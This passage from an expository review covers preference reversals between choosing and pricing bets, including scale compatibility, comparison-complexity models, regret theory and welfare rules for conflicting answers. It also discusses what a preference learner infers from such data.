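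The person in the opening example chose the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. If the fixed sum is $4, these prices imply that the person would choose the $-bet over $4, and $4 over the P-bet. Each of the two extra choices tests one of these implications.

| Choice between the $-bet and $4 | Choice between the P-bet and $4 | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $4 | Intransitive choices: P-bet over $-bet, $-bet over $4, $4 over P-bet | 10% |
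| $4 | $4 | $-bet overpriced | Nearly two-thirds |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | About a quarter, together with the next row |
| $4 | P-bet | $-bet overpriced and P-bet underpriced | |

By this diagnosis, 90% of the reversals came from failures of procedure invariance, and by far the most common failure was overpricing the $-bet. Slovic adds that Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions the same year with a somewhat different method.

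The experiment also addressed the concern that the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism works only for people who satisfy the independence axiom. For payment, participants played whichever of two randomly drawn bets they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices mattered. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that violations of independence could not adequately explain the reversals.

"Overpriced" here means only that the price is too high to fit the person's choices. Slovic says explicitly that the label does not imply that choices reveal true preferences. Someone who gives certainty too much weight when choosing would take a sure $4 over a $-bet that is really worth $5 to them, and the bet would still count as overpriced.

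Scale compatibility should also affect prices for delayed payments, which involve money but no gamble. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people to choose between options such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and to state the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced the later one higher 75% of the time. More than half of the answers were reversals, mostly because people overpriced the later payment relative to their choices.

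Someone who discounts the future at a constant annual rate of about 13.6% would value the two payments equally. Choosing the earlier payment implies a higher rate, while putting a higher price on the later one implies a lower rate. An economist would therefore judge these people to be much less patient from their choices than from their prices.

### Search and decision times

If asking for a price gives money extra weight, people should look at payoffs more when pricing bets than when choosing between them. Schkade and Johnson tested this in 1989 with Mouselab, a computer program that records how long a person looks at each piece of information. Slovic reports that when people reversed their preferences, they had spent a significantly larger share of their time looking at payoffs when pricing than when choosing, but there was little difference when they did not reverse. In a second experiment,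 people tended to start from the payoffs when they priced a bet and from the probabilities when they rated its attractiveness, and their prices and ratings often conflicted.

*Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2016) presents a model that combines extra weight on money with noise. In the model, a stated price equals the bet's true value plus random noise, which averages zero for the P-bet and some positive amount K for the $-bet. Choices follow the true values and take longer when those values are close. Noise produces both kinds of reversal, and K makes the standard kind more common.

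The model makes two predictions about how long people take to choose:

- Choices that lead to reversals should be slower, because noise can more easily flip the order of two bets that are close in value. This prediction does not depend on K.
- Among consistent answers, choices of the $-bet should be slower than choices of the P-bet. A P-bet usually gets the higher price only if the person prefers it by enough to outweigh K, which makes for an easy choice. A $-bet can get the higher price even if the person barely prefers it. This prediction does depend on K.

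In the first experiment, 141 students priced 40 bets, chose between them in pairs, and then priced them again. The analysis used the later prices and adjusted for features of the bets and the participants. Choices in standard reversals took about 9% longer than consistent choices of the P-bet under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, and 12% longer when payment depended only on the order of the prices. Consistent choices of the $-bet took 13 to 17% longer than consistent choices of the P-bet. The exception was that non-standard reversals were not significantly slower under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism.

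The second experiment, with 215 students, was designed to remove K. Some participants ranked bets in groups of six, from most to least preferred, instead of pricing them. Standard reversals became rarer than non-standard ones, but choices that led to reversals were still slower, as expected from noise alone. Another group ranked the bets by their lowest selling price without ever stating the price, and standard reversals also fell sharply in this group. This suggests that producing a number matters more than thinking about selling.

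Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot distinguish scale compatibility from reference dependence, the idea that sellers treat the bet as something they own and overprice it because they see giving up the large prize as a loss. The tasks also affected each other. People who had priced the bets took a median of 13.4 seconds per choice, while those who had ranked them by preference took 9.6 seconds, even though the choices were the same.

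### Eye-tracking

*Attentional shifts and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel, 2021) recorded the eye movements of 59 students. Thirty of them priced 120 bets and the other 29 ranked the same bets in groups of six. Everyone then chose between the bets in pairs.

| | Pricing group | Ranking group |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet priced or ranked above the P-bet | 68.8% | 24.9% |
| $-bet chosen | 29.2% | 33.2% |
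| Standard reversals, as a share of P-bet choices | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| Non-standard reversals, as a share of $-bet choices | 5.0% | 46.4% |
| Looks at the prize per look at the probability, while pricing or ranking | 1.42 | 0.73 |

The two groups made similar choices, so they differ mainly in their valuations. The ranking group favoured the P-bet in both tasks, by somewhat different margins. A single preference can produce that pattern if the two tasks are unequally noisy. The pricing group chose the P-bet about 71% of the time but priced it higher no more than 31% of the time. Symmetric noise that is the same for everyone cannot produce a split that wide, although these figures pool 60 pairs of bets and only 30 people.

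The screens also differed, since the ranking group saw six bets at once and the pricing group saw one. But the shift in attention remained when the researchers counted only eye movements that began and ended on the same number, which excludes comparisons between bets.

To measure overpricing, the researchers first had each person make 32 choices between unrelated bets, then used those choices to estimate what each bet should be worth to that person. Stated prices exceeded the estimates by an average of €4.41 for $-bets and €1.18 for P-bets. Attention directly explains little of the overpricing. Each look at a $-bet's prize went with a price about 3.4 cents higher, and people looked about nine times, which accounts for roughly 30 cents of the €4.41.

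Attention might also depend on whether people see a bet alone or next to another. According to salience theory, which the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed in 2012, people overweight the payoffs that contrast most with the alternative. Someone pricing a single bet compares it with having nothing, so a large prize stands out. Showing people a second bet while they price the first should reduce this contrast and lead to fewer reversals.

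*Attention and salience in preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, 2022) tested this with 256 people online and 64 in an eye-tracking laboratory. Showing a second bet did not reduce reversals. Online, people's prices contradicted 70.3% of their P-bet choices when a second bet was visible and 67.5% when it was not. In the laboratory, the figures were 62.6% and 60.5%.

People looked at the second bet only about twice per valuation. Each look lowered the price of a $-bet by about 0.10 Swiss francs, when the average price was around 16 francs. These results count against salience theory's explanation of reversals but not against scale compatibility, since everyone still had to answer in money.

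### What a learner should expect

If this account is right, valuations contain an offset that depends on the option as well as on the question. In the weighted-sum example, moving from choosing to pricing shifts 0.2 of the weight from probability to prize, so each bet's value changes by

0.2 × (prize score − probability score)

This adds 1.0 to the $-bet and subtracts 1.4 from the P-bet. Subtracting the same amount from every price would not help, because their order would stay the same. A learner that knows each option's attributes could instead estimate how much the weights shift, but it would still have to decide which set of weights to trust.

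The direction of the offset should depend on the unit of the answer. Answers in money should favour the $-bet and answers in probabilities should favour the P-bet, which matches the opposite reversals Butler and Loomes found. Collecting both kinds of answer would reveal the offsets, but averaging the answers would cancel the offsets only if these were equal in size.

A rating scale with no unit avoids the direct match with money, but it may not remove the offset. Schkade and Johnson's participants started from probabilities when they rated bets, and the ratings that Fischer and Hawkins collected still differed from choices.

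Feedback might remove the offset where repetition alone would not. Slovic notes that two teams of economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Most people who answer surveys or rate options get no such feedback. Slovic draws the more radical conclusion from this research that people often construct their preferences while answering.

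### The objection from noise

The main objection to the 1990 diagnosis is that it treats every answer as free of noise. Suppose the P-bet is worth $3.95 to someone and the $-bet $3.90. They always choose accurately, and their prices are right on average but vary, with a standard deviation of $0.50 for the P-bet and $2 for the $-bet. If the fixed sum is $4, this person prices the $-bet above it and the P-bet below it about 26% of the time. They also prefer $4 to either bet, so the diagnosis each time is that they overprice the $-bet.

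If the fixed sum is $3.80 instead, the same person prefers both bets to the money, and every qualifying reversal counts as underpricing of the P-bet. The diagnosis then depends on the sum the experimenter picked, even though neither price is biased. Slips in the choices could also make a person with transitive preferences look intransitive. Li and Loomes later re-examined the 1990 diagnosis, taking noise into account.

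The problem arises partly because the diagnosis uses only the answers that form a reversal, which selects prices that happened to be too high for the $-bet or too low for the P-bet. The average overpricing that Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel measured avoids this selection because it includes every price people stated. Noise that averages to zero cannot explain a gap of €4.41, although an upward skew like the one in Blavatskyy's model might explain part of it.

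## The view that hard comparisons distort stated values

A person with one stable set of values can overprice a bet on average even if none of their individual comparisons is biased. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, attribute this to differences in how hard options are to compare. People who cannot tell how a bet compares with a series of sums of money tend to place it near the middle of the series, and a $-bet is much harder to compare with money than a P-bet is. This explanation, unlike one based on attribute weights, does not require people to value anything differently when they set a price.

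### What makes a comparison hard

Shubatt and Yang measure how easy a comparison is with a ratio:

ease = difference in value / dissimilarity

The dissimilarity between two bets is the average absolute difference in value between their outcomes, compared point by point after ordering each bet's outcomes from best to worst. The ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one bet is at least as good as the other at every point, and it is 0 when the advantages and disadvantages cancel out.

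One pair from their experiment is a 94% chance of $4.75 (the P-bet) and a 19% chance of $23.50 (the $-bet), each with an expected value of $4.47. Compared with a sure $3, the $-bet pays $20.50 more 19% of the time and $3 less 81% of the time. The difference in expected value is 0.19 × $20.50 − 0.81 × $3 = $1.47, while the dissimilarity is 0.19 × $20.50 + 0.81 × $3 = $6.33. The table gives the same calculation for other comparisons, assuming someone who cares only about expected value.

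| Comparison | Difference in value | Dissimilarity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-bet and a sure $3 | $1.47 | $1.83 | 0.80 |
| $-bet and a sure $3 | $1.47 | $6.33 | 0.23 |
| P-bet and a 15% chance of $24 | $0.87 | $6.64 | 0.13 |
| $-bet and a 15% chance of $24 | $0.87 | $1.02 | 0.85 |

The P-bet is easy to compare with money because it is almost a sure payment, and the $-bet is easy to compare with a chance of winning a similar prize. Shubatt and Yang define matching ratios for products with several attributes and for delayed payments.

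### How unbiased comparisons produce biased prices

In the model, people have fixed values but only imprecise access to them. Each comparison gives a signal of +1 if the first option is better and −1 if the second is, plus normal noise that averages zero. The precision of the signal, τ, rises with the ratio. The signal indicates which option is better but not by how much. With only two options, the person picks the one that the signal favours, so

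probability of choosing the better option = Φ(√τ)

This is 50% when the signal carries no information and rises towards 100% as precision grows. Choices are noisy but unbiased in the sense that this figure never falls below 50%.

In a price list, the person knows the order of the sums but gets only a noisy signal of how the bet compares with each one. If those signals carry no information, the bet is equally likely to belong anywhere in the list, and the best guess is the middle. Shubatt and Yang prove that if a bet is equally hard to compare with all n sums, the average switching row approaches (n + 2)/2 as the signals' precision falls to zero. As precision grows, the switching row approaches the correct one.

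Shubatt and Yang's follow-up, *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (2026), simplifies the process. The person checks the bet against many possible sums. Each check either shows whether the bet is worth more or less than that sum or is inconclusive, and hard comparisons are inconclusive more often. The person then states the midpoint of the range of sums they cannot rule out.

That range can extend down to zero for both bets, but it can extend up to $23.50 for the $-bet and only $4.75 for the P-bet. The midpoint therefore tends to be too high for the $-bet and too low for the P-bet. With the noise setting in the follow-up's illustrations, someone who values both bets at $4.47 would on average state about $7.50 for the $-bet and $3.80 for the P-bet. A slightly risk-averse person would choose the P-bet more often than not and still price the $-bet far higher.

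### Testing the measure on choices

Shubatt and Yang collected more than 66,000 choices between phone plans and between payments at different dates, and also used over a million choices between bets from earlier studies. Some participants saw the same problem twice, so the researchers could count how often people contradicted themselves. For phone plans, this happened about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often in the hardest comparisons. The pattern for delayed payments was similar. For bets, the rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%.

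The phone plans provide the clearest test because each problem had a correct answer, which was the cheaper plan for a customer with known usage. In a line fitted to the results, the error rate falls from 32% when the ratio is near 0 to 6% when it is 1. This relationship did not change after controlling for the amount of money at stake, so small differences in cost between the plans do not explain it.

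A constant-noise logit model that used the true savings explained 0.1% of the variation in choice rates between phone-plan problems, while a two-parameter model based on the ratio explained 32%. For bets, the ratio model explained 72%, compared with 59% for cumulative prospect theory, a leading model in which people weight probabilities unevenly. These figures describe average choice rates and provide little information about differences between people.

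### Answers in money, probabilities and delays

To test the predictions about valuations, Shubatt and Yang gave 151 people three P-bets and three $-bets, each at two prize sizes. Another 152 people saw small payments due soon and larger payments due much later, such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. Everyone made 16 direct choices and valued all 12 options with price lists. Some people gave their valuations in money, while others stated the chance of winning $24 that would be equally good (for bets) or the delay at which $27.50 would be equally good (for delayed payments).

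Direct choices favoured the P-bets and the earlier payments. The table gives the median valuations for the nine possible pairs of each kind, adjusted for the size of the prizes.

| Form of the answer | Pairs in which the median favoured the P-bet or the earlier payment | Differences between medians |
|---|---|---|
| Bets, in money | 0 of 9 | $-bet higher by $0.88 to $1.50 |
| Bets, as a chance of $24 | 9 of 9 | P-bet higher by 27 to 32 percentage points |
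| Payments, in money today | 2 of 9 | From $1.88 in favour of the later payment to $0.38 in favour of the earlier one |
| Payments, as a delay for $27.50 | 9 of 9 | Equivalent delay shorter by 443 to 574 days for the earlier payment |

At the group level, choices and valuations no longer conflicted when people stated their valuations in something other than money. The result for delayed payments matters most because that test was new, whereas Butler and Loomes had already found something similar for bets.

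The medians also count against Blavatskyy's model, in which the average of a person's prices, but not the median, can conflict with their usual choice. But the medians in the table are across people, not across one person's repeated answers, so they could still fit his model if people differed in unusual ways.

Agreement with choices does not show that the probability answers were accurate. Shubatt and Yang's best fit to their data on choices between bets implies a utility of roughly w^0.54 for a prize of w dollars. Suppose someone with that utility and no distortion stated each bet's value as an equally good chance of winning $24. Their answer for the 94% chance of $4.75 would be about 20 percentage points higher than for the 19% chance of $23.50. The median answer was 28 points higher. The same person would price the 94% bet about $3.15 above the 19% bet, but the median price was $1.50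 below. If this utility describes the participants, both formats distorted their answers, and the probability format happened to push them in the direction of their choices.

Participants also reported how unsure they were about each valuation. Their uncertainty was 56% higher for $-bets than for P-bets when they answered in money, but 16% lower when they answered in probabilities. For later payments, their uncertainty was 32% lower than for earlier ones when they answered in delays, and 10% higher when they answered in money, though the 10% difference was not statistically significant. People with above-average uncertainty reversed their preferences more often, by about 16 percentage points for both bets and payments, though the result for bets fell just short of conventional significance.

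### Four formats, four orderings

The follow-up compared formats more directly by having 252 participants value pairs of bets with equal expected values, such as a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3. The table shows which bet in a pair most people valued more highly for each kind of number they had to supply.

| Number that people supplied | $30 at 2% or 4%, against $3 or $6 at 20% | $30 at 16% or 18%, against $24 or $27 at 20% |
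|---|---|---|
| A prize won with a 20% chance | Riskier bet | Safer bet |
| A prize won with a 50% chance | Riskier bet | Riskier bet |
| A chance of winning $30 | Safer bet | Riskier bet |
| A chance of winning $40 | Safer bet | Safer bet |

Suppose that each person has a single preference, that most of their answers in every format reflect it, and that noise is independent across answers. If a and b are the probabilities that a person's answers in two formats match their true preference, the person contradicts themselves with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This cannot exceed one half when a and b are both at least one half, however much people differ from one another. For the pair with a 2% chance of $30, 73% of people gave contradictory answers when they supplied a prize to go with a 50% chance and a chance to go with a $40 prize, which is above this limit.

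Some answers were so obvious that Shubatt and Yang filled them in. For example, they assumed people would say exactly $3 if asked what prize, won with a 20% chance, is worth the same as a 20% chance of $3. The 73% figure does not depend on these assumed answers, because participants supplied all four answers behind it.

### Evidence from other price lists

Prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) predicts a "fourfold pattern" in which people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider (2023), in *Choice lists and ‘standard patterns’ of risk-taking*, found this pattern in price lists. When people saw the same choices one at a time, they avoided risk for unlikely gains and sought it for unlikely losses, the opposite of the prediction. In 2026 the same researchers and Ryan Oprea proposed a model in which imprecise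 thinking produces the fourfold pattern in valuations but not in direct choices.

A pull to the centre explains the pattern in the lists, since it raises the valuation of unlikely gains and lowers that of likely ones. It does not explain why single choices show the opposite pattern. In Shubatt and Yang's model, single choices follow the person's true preferences, so those preferences would have to show the opposite of the fourfold pattern.

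Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, also found more risk-taking in lists than in single choices. The pull to the centre would produce this only for bets whose true value lies below the middle of the list. A simpler possible explanation is that people like middle rows whatever the bet. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) estimated this "compromise effect" separately from preferences, using data from 550 people.

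A test could distinguish a liking for middle rows from the effect of hard comparisons. People could value a 79% chance of $30 using two lists, one offering sure sums and the other an 80% chance of various prizes. Comparisons in the first list are hard, but those in the second are easy because one option nearly dominates the other in most rows. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts little distortion in the second list, whereas a general liking for middle rows should affect both.

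*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, combining 812 estimates of prospect-theory parameters from 166 papers. How a study elicited preferences predicted its estimates better than any other study characteristic. Price lists were associated with less curved utility and less sensitivity to probabilities than single choices. Lists with probabilities that varied from row to row produced greater sensitivity to probabilities than lists of sure sums, as expected if answers are pulled towards the middle of the list.

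Imai and colleagues describe these results as potential violations of procedure invariance and warn against reading them as causal, because studies that use different methods may also differ in other ways. The method also explained only a modest share of the total variation, about 18% for utility curvature and 8% for sensitivity to probability. That is a little over a third of what all the recorded study characteristics explained together, which was 49.5% for curvature and 21.5% for sensitivity.

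### Where the accounts differ

Scale compatibility also predicts that the ordering flips when people answer in probabilities instead of money, and Shubatt and Yang suggest that their model can formalise it. But extra weight on money should depend on the unit of the answer, while in their model the whole yardstick matters. In the four-format experiment, people supplied a dollar prize in two of the formats, yet the typical ordering differed between those two for the pairs with higher chances. This favours the hard-comparison account, though only weakly, since 53% of individuals contradicted themselves between the two formats, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

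The evidence from P-bet prices is mixed. A pull to the centre should lower these prices, and sellers in the 1971 study did price P-bets slightly below expected value. But in the later eye-tracking study, people overpriced P-bets relative to their choices. They would make that error if they started from the prize and adjusted too little, but not if their prices were pulled to the centre. The model also leaves out the extra attention people give to prizes when they set prices.

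The model also needs a centre, which a price list supplies. People who simply name a price see no list. The model can still apply to them if they consider every amount from zero to the top prize, but that is an assumption.

A deeper problem is that the model assumes choices are unbiased. In the data on bets and payments, Shubatt and Yang estimated preferences from choices and counted departures from those preferences as errors. To show directly that valuations are wrong, researchers need options with a known value. Oprea tried this in 2024 by asking people to value a 10% chance of $25 and a certain payment of 10% of $25, and found similar distortions in both. But *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, a re-analysis of his data, attributes the similarity to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on comprehension questions.

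Self-reported uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for a known value. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three methods for identifying choices that people could improve, including one based on confidence, and found that the methods picked out different choices.

### What happens to a learner that assumes constant noise

Even if choices are unbiased, a learner can misread how strong a preference is. Suppose that people follow a probit rule:

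probability of choosing A over B = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / dissimilarity)

Suppose two pairs of options both have a gap in value of 6, but the dissimilarity is 2 in the first pair and 10 in the second. People choose the better option Φ(3) = 99.9% of the time in the first pair and Φ(0.6) = 73% of the time in the second. A learner that assumes constant noise infers gaps of 3 and 0.6, a ratio of 5 to 1, even though the true gaps are equal, and observing more choices makes it more certain of this wrong ratio.

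This example uses the general family of models that Shubatt and Yang build on. Their own measures do not allow a ratio above 1, but the problem remains. With the curve they fitted to choices between bets, people pick the better option 85% of the time when the ratio is 1 and 55% of the time when it is 0.2. If the gap in value is the same in both cases, a learner using the logit choice model would infer gaps of 1.73 and 0.21, the first about eight times the second.

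Errors of this kind can also reverse the order of options. Suppose A is worth 6 more than B, and C is worth 4 more than B. The dissimilarity is 2 between B and C, and 10 between A and each of the others. Under the probit rule, people choose A over B 73% of the time, C over B 98% of the time, and A over C 58% of the time.

If a learner fits the logit model to equal numbers of these comparisons, its scores rank the options by overall win rate, which is 70% for C and 65% for A. C's rate is higher because C is also compared with an option it beats easily. The learner therefore ranks C above A, even though A is worth more and wins their direct comparison.

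The error can be large. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) estimates that failing to account properly for inattention errors on a more complex type of task biases measured risk aversion by 50% for the median person.

A learner could instead let noise grow with dissimilarity. Shubatt and Yang prove that choices then identify the person's values, except for their scale and starting point, and the curve that links choice rates to the ratio of value difference to dissimilarity. The proof assumes that their formula for dissimilarity is correct, and the learner must know every option's attributes to use the formula.

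Stated values can help too, if the learner compares answers to equally difficult questions. For example, a person could value a 30% chance of $10 against sure sums, then a 15% chance of $10 against 50% chances of the same sums. Halving every probability leaves the ratio unchanged, so in the model both answers contain the same distortion if the person satisfies expected utility theory. A difference between the average answers to the two questions would therefore be evidence about preferences. The usual prices for a P-bet and a $-bet do not meet this condition, because one bet is much harder to compare with money than the other.

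## The view that there is no single preference to recover

Noise, offsets and hard comparisons can all distort a value that exists before anyone asks about it. Slovic argues that for many options no such value exists, because people often construct a preference while answering. He illustrates three views of preference with a joke about baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which matches the view that preferences exist like body temperature and people can misreport them. The second calls them as they are, which matches the view that people know their preferences as they know the multiplication table. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, which matches the view that people construct preferences when asked. Slovic thinks the research fits this third view best.

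### How people might construct a preference

Someone choosing between two jobs might ignore what the jobs have in common, dismiss the small differences and take the job that is better on whatever matters most. If asked what salary would make the jobs equally attractive, the same person might start from the current salary and adjust it. Both methods are sensible, and they can favour different jobs. On the constructivist view, the person had no existing preference between the jobs for either answer to distort.

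Slovic limits this claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, careers, homes and surgical treatments. It may also apply to people who compare long chatbot answers on subjects they barely know.

In an experiment Slovic published in 1975, people adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally attractive. The options included baseball players with different batting averages and home-run totals, and typists with different speeds and accuracy. In a later session, people chose between the options they had matched. They tended to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, rather than choosing at random. This fits the constructivist view, but it would also happen if people had settled values and the matching task distorted how they expressed them.

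The Las Vegas data are more suggestive. For one pair of bets, the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. About 88% of all the gamblers priced the $-bet higher, as did 87% of those who had chosen the P-bet. Their choices therefore barely predicted which bet they priced higher, as one would expect if they had produced the two answers separately.

Other data show a stronger link. Based on Braga's figures, people in Grether and Plott's flat-fee group priced the $-bet higher in 89% of the cases where they chose it, but in only 59% of the cases where they chose the P-bet. With real money, the figures were 87% and 73%. Choices and prices seem to have had something in common, but these data pool six pairs of bets, so some of the link may come from pairs in which one bet was more popular in both tasks.

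If people construct their preferences, the way a survey asks its questions helps shape the preferences it records. Slovic and two colleagues drew this conclusion about surveys that ask what people would pay for environmental improvements. They wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", helping people consider all aspects of the question and combine them into a value they could defend.

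### Settled preferences that run in a circle

People might also contradict themselves because they have settled preferences that are not transitive. Loomes and Sugden (1983), in *A Rationale for Preference Reversal*, explained reversals in this way with regret theory, which assumes that people care about how an outcome compares with what the other option would have given them. A person prefers option A to option B if

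Σ p_j Ψ(a_j, b_j) > 0

Here p_j is the probability of event j, a_j and b_j are what the two options pay in that event, and Ψ(x, y) measures the advantage of receiving x when the alternative was y. Swapping the two sums reverses the sign of Ψ. The theory also assumes regret aversion, meaning that large differences count disproportionately, so if x > y > z, then Ψ(x, z) is greater than Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

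Suppose an experimenter will draw one of ten numbered balls, and the same draw decides what every option pays.

| Option | Balls 1–3 | Balls 4–7 | Balls 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | $16 | $0 | $0 |
| P-bet | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| Sure sum | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Let Ψ be the square of the difference in dollars, counted in favour of the larger sum. Each ball is equally likely, so it is enough to add up the squares:

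- **P-bet or $-bet:** The P-bet pays $8 more on four balls (4 × 64 = 256), and the $-bet pays $8 more on three (3 × 64 = 192). The person chooses the P-bet.
- **$-bet or $5:** The $-bet pays $11 more on three balls (363), and the sure sum pays $5 more on seven (175). The person chooses the $-bet.
- **$5 or P-bet:** The sure sum pays $5 more on three balls (75), and the P-bet pays $3 more on seven (63). The person chooses the $5.

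These choices form a cycle. This person would be indifferent between the $-bet and $6.33, and between the P-bet and $4.83, so if they answer every question accurately, they will choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher. This violates only transitivity. Procedure invariance holds, because the prices express the same preferences as the choices between each bet and a sure sum.

Unlike scale compatibility, the theory also predicts that the reversal would disappear if each bet had its own draw. The prices would stay the same, but the weighted squares would become 36.5 for the $-bet and 31.4 for the P-bet, so the person would now choose the $-bet.

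*Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) tested regret theory with choices alone, so that no difference between choosing and pricing could produce a cycle. Braga reports the combined results of four such experiments, in which 576 people made 1,856 sets of three choices. Of these, 13.9% formed the cycle that regret theory predicts and 2.9% formed the opposite cycle.

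Regret cannot explain all reversals. A sure $8 pays at least as much as the P-bet on every ball, so anyone who prefers the P-bet to the $-bet must also prefer $8 to the $-bet. They should therefore never price the $-bet above $8. Braga notes that in many reversals, the price of the $-bet is well above the P-bet's prize. Tversky and colleagues, who in 1990 traced few reversals to intransitive choices, also concluded that their results violated regret theory.

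However, a 1989 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no evidence that pricing bets changed people's preferences. One group of 93 people only chose between bets, while another 93 both chose between and priced the same bets. The choices implied by the second group's prices did not differ significantly from the first group's actual choices. The P-bets offered a 60 to 80% chance of winning, compared with 81 to 97% in most reversal studies, and these lower chances may have given regret a larger role.

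The cycles also depend on presentation. Starmer and Sugden found in 1998 that cycles were less common when each bet appeared on its own strip than when a shared grid lined up the payoffs. If regret depends on how easily people can compare payoffs, even these intransitive preferences are partly a product of how the bets are displayed.

A learner can handle intransitive preferences more easily than constructed ones. It could estimate Ψ and predict every pairwise choice correctly, though it could not reduce those choices to one score per option.

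### A rule that ranks only what people never contradict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to rank options without assuming that a true preference exists. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice, which are features that may affect behaviour but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the order of a list. Their rule is:

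x ranks above y if, in every admissible situation where x is available, the person does not choose y.

The admissible situations are those the analyst accepts as guidance. The rule concerns choices, so a learner must first translate prices into choices. It can treat the higher-priced bet as the one the person picked, as the payment scheme in the 1990 experiment did. The table shows the rule applied to three pairs, with invented answers for the first two and the opening example for the last.

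| Option A | Option B | Direct choice | Prices of A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $10 | 40% chance of $10 | A | $4.50 and $3.50 | A ranks above B |
| 80% chance of $10 | 30% chance of $12 | A | $7 and $3 | A ranks above B |
| P-bet | $-bet | A | $3 and $5 | No ranking |

In the top row, A dominates B, but the rule's reason for ranking A higher is that the person always picks it. In the middle row, neither option dominates, and the choice and the prices agree. In the bottom row, the rule doesn't rank either option above the other.

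Not ranking two bets is different from ranking them equally. If the person were indifferent between the P-bet and the $-bet, adding ten cents to every payoff of the P-bet would make them prefer it. But this person would still price the P-bet about $1.90 below the $-bet, so their choices and prices would still conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle if people choose something from every finite set of options. Suppose the rule ranked some options in a circle, and the person had to choose among them. Each option would rank below another available option, so the person could not choose any of them, which contradicts the assumption.

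The proof relies on choices from sets of more than two options, which pairwise comparisons do not provide. With only the three pairwise choices from the regret example, the rule would reproduce the circle. If the person also picked the P-bet from all three options, the rule would no longer rank the sure $5 above the P-bet, and the circle would break.

The rule is also the most informative one that never overrules an admissible choice. If it leaves x and y unranked, any rule that ranked x above y would have to disregard at least one occasion when the person chose y although x was available.

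When people behave as if they have a separate utility function for each way of asking, the rule requires all of those functions to agree. A learner could therefore fit one reward function to choices and another to prices, and rank one option above another only when both functions do.

The drawback is that each additional way of asking can remove rankings but never add any. In the earlier weighted-sum example, the weight on the probability score was 0.6 for choices and 0.4 for prices. An option with a better chance of winning but a smaller prize therefore ranks higher only if its lead in probability score is more than 1.5 times its deficit in prize score. If the learner also admits a question that lowers the weight on probability to 0.2, the lead must be more than four times the deficit. If it admits questions that move the weight to 0 and to 1, only options that are better on both attributes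 rank higher.

Noise makes the problem worse because, under a literal reading of the rule, one careless answer among thousands erases a ranking. A learner could instead look at what the person usually picks under each condition, then require those usual picks to agree across conditions. Bernheim and Rangel warn against taking a majority across conditions, because an analyst can invent any number of variations of one condition, and a rare condition may be the one in which people decide best.

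They do allow the analyst to exclude situations in which people misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into traffic after looking only to the left, but this doesn't mean they want to be hit. Similarly, a learner could discard prices from people who demonstrably misunderstood the payment mechanism.

Asking people which of their conflicting answers should count does not avoid the problem. Bernheim and Rangel point out that their reply is another choice made under its own conditions. It resolves the conflict only if someone has already decided to give it priority.

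### The search for an inner rational agent

Many economists hope to recover what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They say it doesn't explain how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

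In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, people who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while people who were given the mug and could sell it asked for $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Their main argument uses an imaginary cafeteria customer, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. To find Joe's true preference, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much healthier the fruit would be, but those facts may not determine which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error by following his inclination towards whichever food is more prominent, and his choices depend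 on the display just as Joe's do.

If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and there would be no reason to think Joe already had that ranking.

A learner that estimates an offset and subtracts it faces the same objection. Infante and colleagues discuss a similar method for making medical decisions for an unconscious patient. The analyst takes the patient's earlier survey answers, fits a model that includes distorted probabilities and loss aversion, then removes both distortions and uses what remains. The calculation always gives a result, but that result is the patient's own preference only if the patient had an undistorted preference to begin with.

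The objection is weaker where there is an independent standard for judging choices. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake. They also describe Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule as "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so many options unranked, and they see excluding suspect choices as a form of purification.

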